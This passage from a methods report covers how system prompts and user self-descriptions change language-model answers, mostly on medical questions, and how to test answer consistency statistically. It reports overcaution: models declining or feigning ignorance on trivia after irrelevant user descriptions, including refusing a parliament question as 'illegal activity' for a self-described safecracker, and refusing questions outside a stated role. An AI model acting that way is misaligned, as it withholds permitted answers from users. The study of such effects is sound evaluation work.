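Users also volunteer information about themselves, which can change the answer even if the deployer does nothing. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed a short self-description before each question in the user's message, so their results don't measure the effect of describing the reader in a system prompt.

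One study tested six general models (three versions of Claude, two of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1) on five datasets covering trivia, short factual questions, biomedical research, graduate-level science, and checking statements against tables. The descriptions of the reader either suited the question or were drawn at random from a large public collection. The correct answer did not depend on who was asking.

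Descriptions unrelated to the question did the most harm. On PubMedQA, the biomedical set, they significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models. Claude Sonnet 3, the weakest, fell 22.1 percentage points, from 40.2% to 18.1%, while the other five lost between 3 and 9 points. On graduate-level science questions, no model's accuracy changed significantly.

PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. Claude Sonnet 3 scored 18%, probably because it often gave no usable answer. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases, across all models and datasets, in which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the response was correct. In 868 of them, the model said it did not know something it had answered without the description. When a user described as a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question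 did not seem related to the user's background. When a user described as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model replied that it would not help with illegal activities.

Akpinar and colleagues also tested descriptions that implied different reading levels, using only the three Claude models. On PubMedQA, Sonnet 3 scored 31.0% for readers at the lowest level and 40.8% for those at the highest. The gap was smaller for the newer Sonnet 3.5, which scored 51.1% and 52.2% on PubMedQA, and 48.5% and 53.8% on graduate-level science. Haiku 3.5 showed no significant differences by reading level.

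All these experiments already used a system prompt describing the model as an objective assistant meant to give accurate, clear and concise answers. In a preliminary comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this prompt cut the relative change caused by unrelated descriptions from 22% to 0.3% for Sonnet 3.5, but only from 89% to 58% for Sonnet 3. A deployer can therefore use such a prompt to reduce the effect of self-descriptions, but the size of the reduction depends on the model.

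Models also adjust their style to what they learn about a user. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT and Claude wrote more complex explanations of a diagnosis for patients with more education. Matching complexity to education is usually helpful, but the explanations still tended to be harder to read than public-health guidance recommends.

### Fixing the facts and freeing the wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt meant to let models adapt their style to the reader without changing the facts. They asked six general models four questions about quitting smoking, with twelve user self-descriptions that varied in age and expertise. A program checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms.

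Without a system prompt, five of the six models gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise than to novices. The largest gap was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave novices an average of 4.2 facts and experts 2.7. Telling a model that its readers are experts could therefore mean they get less information, if the model treats the basics as already known. Novices had a different disadvantage with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which referred them to a doctor or another authority in 69% of answers, compared with 26% for experts. The novice and expert descriptions also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not fully explain these differences.

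The system prompt set what Yousefi and colleagues call a "factual floor". It listed the facts that every user should receive when relevant, including the names of the prescription drugs, and let the model adapt its vocabulary, tone and examples. It also instructed the model not to shorten an answer because the user seemed young or inexpert. The facts in the table do not cover a question about pregnancy, for which the correct advice is different.

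| Model | Facts out of 7, without and with the prompt | Words per answer, without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10, 4.66 | 194, 248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71, 5.08 | 199, 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01, 5.14 | 1,117, 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41, 5.77 | 1,123, 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86, 6.05 | 453, 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14, 5.53 | 622, 296 |

Without the prompt, the share of answers that named a prescription drug differed between age groups by 32 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model. With it, the differences were 10 points or less. The gap between novices and experts also narrowed in three of the five models that had one.

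Some of the gains in the table were to be expected, because the prompt listed most of the facts that the program then counted. The count also leaves out everything else in an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers became less than half as long but kept the same number of listed facts, so the cuts must have removed unlisted material, which could have been padding or useful advice. Grok's answers mentioned health risks less often (63% of answers, down from 83%), even though the prompt listed them. A deployer who copies this approach needs to list every fact that matters and check the answers for each one.

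The list also needs to state its exceptions. Yousefi and colleagues instructed the models not to recommend nicotine replacement or prescription drugs during pregnancy, and none of the answers they spot-checked by hand recommended a prescription drug. Their prompt made no such exception for teenagers, for whom US regulators have not approved the prescription drugs, and the share of answers to teenagers that named one rose to between 75% and 100%. Some of those answers may have warned against the drugs, but the program counted warnings and recommendations alike.

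## Testing whether answers stay consistent across prompts

A deployer who rewrites a system prompt needs to know whether the substance of the answers has changed. Comparing one old answer with one new answer can't settle this, because a model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. A full test measures agreement in three situations:

- across wordings, where the system prompts mean the same thing but differ in phrasing or layout
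- across roles, where the prompts give the model different jobs, such as nurse and physician
- across runs, where the deployer submits the same prompt and question again

Agreement across wordings and across roles together make up cross-prompt consistency. A new role can reasonably change an answer's tone or depth, but the correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on who states it. (Abdullahi and colleagues' "consistency rate" for triage was something else, the match between a model's written label and its most probable one.)

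Agreement across runs sets the standard for the other two. Suppose that under prompt A the model gives answer *k* with probability $p_k$, and under prompt B with probability $q_k$. Two runs under A agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, and one run under each prompt agrees with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. The average agreement within the prompts exceeds the agreement between them by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Bigr) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

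which is zero only if the two prompts give every answer the same probability.

For example, if the model splits 80–20 between two answers under both prompts, any two runs agree 68% of the time. A deployer who ran each prompt once would see 32% disagreement and might blame the new prompt, which had no effect. If the new prompt changed the split to 50–50, runs under different prompts would agree 50% of the time, while runs under the same prompt would agree 59% of the time on average. The prompt change would then account for only nine of the 50 percentage points of disagreement.

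### Consistently wrong

Hariprasad's experiment on medical questions measured consistency as well as accuracy. The consistency score for a question is the share of its five wordings that led to the most common answer, so the answers A, B, B, B, A score 0.6. One wording stated a physician's role, so the score reflects agreement across roles as well as wordings.

Gemma 2, a general model with 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent of the five models but not the most accurate. Hariprasad found that it gave the same answer under all five wordings on 127 of 200 medical exam questions from MedQA, and 50 of those answers (39%) were correct. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was correct about 41% of the time, so perfect agreement was no evidence that this model's answer was correct.

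The same parameters produce the answer under every prompt, so an error learned in training can persist however the prompt is worded. A model can also look consistent because of a habit unrelated to medicine, such as favouring one option letter. When Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) shuffled the answer options for MedGemma-4B, a specialised medical model, in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time. In one case it chose B both before and after the shuffle, although B now stood for a different answer. A model that always chose B would appear perfectly consistent in any test that rewords the prompt but keeps the options in order.

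Testers should also decide beforehand how to count missing answers, and report accuracy alongside consistency. The specialised model Meditron-7B gave no valid answer in 99% of its attempts at PubMedQA. Five non-answers agree with one another, so Hariprasad's formula should give a consistency near 1, but the reported figure is 0.010.

### The same content in another style

"Take 500 mg twice a day" and "Take one 500 mg tablet each morning and each evening" differ in style but not in content, so word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L can't measure consistency.

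*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used a better definition of consistency. It asked each question about a patient's record in two wordings and counted the answers as consistent if they meant the same thing, whether or not they were right. Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, was consistent 97.3% of the time, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was consistent only 43.4% of the time.

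### How much wording matters

In early measurements, changing only a prompt's formatting could greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested general models of that period on 53 tasks, using ten prompt formats for each. The formats differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and on one task the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 varied by 76 points.

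Formatting could also reverse a comparison between models. When one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points, changing the format gave the other a lead of at least two points 14% of the time. In most of these reversals, both the original lead and the reversed one were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A significance test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not in the choice of wording.

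A prompt's original wording may also be unrepresentative. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that a benchmark's original instructions outperformed the average of their paraphrases in 72.5% of cases on OpenAI's models of the time.

Part of the sensitivity to prompts found in early studies came from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven general models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program read the model's choice from the probabilities of the options. When a language model instead judged Gemma's written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

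A stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, which they take as further evidence that templates matter little. But at least one template changed the result on the other 27%, and on GPQA Diamond, the hard science test, that share was 48%.

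A likely reason is that most wordings help on some questions and hurt on others, and much of this cancels out in the average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the wording and the question.

Newer reasoning models are also sensitive to changes in wording. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) altered the text of the task itself and tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The reasoning models were less robust than ordinary ones on some tasks. Natural changes of syntax or style generally harmed performance more than spelling mistakes did.

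### Specialised models

Few studies have directly tested specialised models under reworded system prompts. The closest evidence comes from experiments that reword the task instruction or the question.

The first results suggested that specialisation made models more sensitive to prompt wording. Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, had 12 medical professionals write their own instructions for 16 tasks on hospital notes. For some models and tasks, scores under the best and worst instructions differed by up to 0.6 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The three clinical models were more sensitive than the four general ones. However, several tasks had only 86 records, so chance probably widened some of the gaps.

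A larger comparison on newer models found no clear pattern in whether medical or general models answered more consistently. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 medical questions in up to ten ways each and gave them to 16 general and medical models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, always with the same instruction to act as a careful medical reasoning assistant. They paired medical models with general ones of the same family and size. On DiagnosisQA, the easier of their two tests, none of the seven pairs differed significantly in how often a rewording changed the answer. With 100 questions per test, they could have missed a modest difference.

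The results also depend on whether one counts rewordings or questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 7% of the rewordings on DiagnosisQA changed the answer. But because each question was reworded several times, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right on 20% of the questions. The medical model Qwen3-8B-Biomedical did slightly better on this second measure on DiagnosisQA, at 18%, but much worse on MedQA, at 37%. Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into lay language were among the most disruptive changes, and real users do both.

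Models often changed their answers while remaining about as confident as before, so deployers can't rely on stable confidence instead of testing.

Medical models that also read images seem to have a similar problem. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports that switching between equivalent prompts changed their scores by up to 20 points, and that medical fine-tuning could increase this sensitivity to the prompt.

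### Whether a model keeps its role

Consistency across runs matters for style as well as facts, since a deployer who gives a model a role presumably wants it to stay in that role. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five general-purpose models roles defined by occupation, mood, personality or politics. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted, and the researchers ran everything five times. GPT-4o labelled the open-ended answers by the trait they expressed, and its labels agreed fairly well with human ones (a kappa of 0.68 on 100 examples).

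Reusens and colleagues measured consistency by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Here *X* is the set of possible labels and *P(x)* is the share of answers with label *x*. *H* is 0 if every answer gets the same label and 1 if the answers are split evenly among the labels. With two labels, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, so one label can dominate even when *H* is moderate.

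Occupations were fairly stable, with average entropies between 0.21 and 0.42 depending on the model, while those for political roles ranged from 0.36 to 0.70. The models expressed their roles most consistently in surveys, essays and posts. In chat, they expressed assigned traits no more consistently than traits nobody had mentioned, to within statistical error. This is partly because a question about music, for example, gives a model playing an economist little reason to mention economics.

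Assigned roles also introduced traits that the prompts had not requested. Qwen2.5-32B came across as introverted in the economist role and as extroverted in the other five occupations. None of these measurements assess accuracy, and a model could keep an economist's manner perfectly while getting the economics wrong.

### A procedure for comparing prompts

A deployer can separate the effect of a prompt from the other causes of change by running the same questions under several conditions:

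| Condition | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Baseline, repeated | Answers vary this much from run to run anyway |
| No system prompt | The model already answers this way by default |
| Minimal prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") | Any system prompt would have the same effect |
| One-line role | The role does all the work, and the other instructions add nothing |
| Full prompt | None, since this is the prompt on trial |
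| Irrelevant prompt of equal length | Extra text produces the effect, whatever it says |
| Full prompt, reworded twice | The effect depends on one particular phrasing |

The irrelevant prompt should not name another profession, because some models refuse questions outside their stated expertise. It could describe a museum's opening hours instead. *SyPS* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, tested the influence of phrasing by comparing each of its main cues with two paraphrases. On one dataset, a validation-seeking cue had an effect of 0.224 in its original wording and an average of 0.198 when paraphrased, so the effect did not depend on one particular wording.

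The test itself has six steps:

1. Collect questions that real users ask, with correct answers or a list of the facts an answer must contain. Set some aside for the final check.
2. Fix the model version, temperature, output limit, supplied documents and order of answer options. Put any format that the scoring program needs into the user's message, so that every condition includes it.
3. Run each question several times under each condition, in random order, so that an outage or a silent update at the provider affects all conditions alike.
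4. Repeat calls that fail for technical reasons. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
5. Score the claims without knowing which prompt produced them. Score length, reading level and tone separately.
6. Choose a prompt, then compare it with the baseline on the questions set aside.

Keeping the model version fixed includes keeping its numerical precision fixed. Deployers often save memory by storing each of a model's parameters in four bits instead of 16. Alkaeed and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on DiagnosisQA at both precisions, and found that at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct on 12% of questions at 16 bits and 20% at four bits. A prompt tested on the 16-bit model may therefore behave differently on the four-bit version.

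The reserved questions protect against choosing a prompt that scored well by chance. Suppose ten new prompts are exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured difference has an independent random error with a standard error of two points. The best of the ten will appear to gain about three points on average, and that gain will vanish on fresh questions. If the deployer revises the prompt after seeing the final result, they need new questions for the next check.

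### A worked example with 400 questions

Suppose a deployer runs a baseline and a new prompt once each on the same 400 questions. The baseline gets 280 right. The new prompt loses 30 of these and gains 34 others:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 250 | 30 |
| Baseline wrong | 34 | 86 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, yet correctness has changed on 64 questions, or 16%. With *g* gains and ℓ losses among *n* questions,

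$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g - \ell}{n} \qquad \text{share of questions changed} = \frac{g + \ell}{n}$$

The average hides the changes because it subtracts losses from gains. Otmakhova and colleagues measure fragility with the second formula. They count gains as well as losses because a model that gets a question right in only one wording still depends on the wording.

The 95% interval for the change in accuracy has to respect the pairing of the answers:

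$$\frac{g-\ell}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{g + \ell - \frac{(g-\ell)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 1.0 ± 3.9 points, or −2.9 to +4.9. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would widen the margin to ±6.3 points, because it would ignore that both prompts were tested on the same easy and hard questions.

McNemar's test uses only the 64 questions that changed. If the two prompts are equally accurate, each of these was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

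$$\chi^2 = \frac{(g-\ell)^2}{g+\ell} = \frac{(34-30)^2}{34+30} = 0.25$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.62. Chance would easily produce a split as uneven as 34 to 30. With 64 changes, it would take about 40 gains against 24 losses to bring the p-value just below 0.05.

A large p-value doesn't mean that the prompts are interchangeable. The interval still includes a loss of almost three points, and McNemar's test checks only whether gains and losses balance, not how many there are. A prompt with four gains and no losses would raise accuracy by the same one point but change the result on only 1% of the questions. A deployer whose experts had already approved the old answers would much prefer that prompt. Someone should read the first prompt's 30 losses, since one new error about a drug dose could matter more than all 34 gains.

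The 16% figure may understate the change, because the two prompts may have produced different wrong answers to some of the 86 questions that both got wrong. But run-to-run variation accounts for some of the 64. In Kassis's three baseline runs, 11.1% of questions switched, which works out at an average of 7.4% between two runs. If this deployer's model varied as much, the new prompt would have roughly doubled the normal rate of change.

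More questions would narrow the interval. If the result changes on 16% of questions, a margin of two points requires about 1,500 questions and a margin of one point about 6,100. Repeating each question also helps by reducing run-to-run variation, but five runs of 400 questions do not count as 2,000 separate questions, so the deployer should average each question's runs before comparing the averages.

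MedGemma-4B is a real example of this pattern. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked it 4,183 medical exam questions, first for a direct answer and then with an instruction to reason step by step. They left the system prompt at its default. With the instruction, the model got 750 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 512 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Accuracy therefore fell by 5.7 points, while correctness changed on 30% of the questions. The paired interval for the change in accuracy is about −7.3 to −4.0 points, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the fall.

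The fall may still not reflect a loss of medical knowledge, because some chains of reasoning may have reached the 256-token output limit before giving an answer, and the scoring program counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong. When Sadanandan and Behzadan read the model's choice directly from the probabilities of the four options, it scored 51.8%, better than with either prompt. Tests therefore need to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

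### Comparing open answers claim by claim

An open-ended answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses too much information. The scorer can instead split it into claims, each short enough to be true or false by itself but complete with its numbers, units and conditions. For example, "Avoid this drug if you are pregnant" is one claim because removing the condition would change its meaning.

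In a constructed example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting. The table compares the claims in the baseline answer with those in the answers under two new prompts.

| Claim in the baseline's answer | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen while taking warfarin | Same, in technical language | Contradicted: "a low dose is fine" |
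| The combination raises the risk of bleeding | Same | Missing |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller | Missing | Same |
| Black stools can be a sign of bleeding | Missing | Missing |

With both prompts, the model left out two claims. Prompt A also changed the style, while prompt B reversed the main advice. The two answers could still receive about the same score on a single measure of similarity.

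Software can do some of the matching with natural language inference, in which a model estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If two claims imply each other, they have the same content. If only one implies the other, it is more specific, and the difference counts as lost detail rather than a contradiction. For example, "avoid ibuprofen and aspirin" implies "avoid ibuprofen", but not the reverse.

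Alkaeed and colleagues checked that their reworded questions kept the original meaning by testing whether the original and the rewording each implied the other. Similarity scores based on word meanings were too crude, since they can be high even for opposites such as "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". A rewording passed if at least two of three inference models gave an implication probability of at least 0.85 in both directions. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and a clinician accepted all but 15 of those.

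The check therefore lets through very few changes of meaning, at least for exam questions. The clinician did not review the 224 rewordings that failed, so the check may reject many faithful ones. In a comparison of answers, such a mistake would make a harmless change of style look like an inconsistency. A specialist should read the claims the software marks as different and a sample of those it marks as the same.

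To measure omissions, the scorer needs a fixed list of required facts, because even two runs of the same prompt will include different details. For each question, the scorer records the share of required facts that the answer states correctly and the number of false claims it makes. A long answer has more room for both, so neither figure is enough alone. The list should mark the facts whose absence could cause harm, so that a missing warning counts for more than a missing definition.

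These scores fit into the same paired comparison. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two prompts' scores on question *i*, averaged over runs, with mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$. The 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

The interval for the 400 questions is the special case in which every difference is −1, 0 or +1. As in that example, large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the deployer should also count the questions where an answer lost a required fact or contradicted the baseline, and compare that count with the same count for two runs of the baseline.
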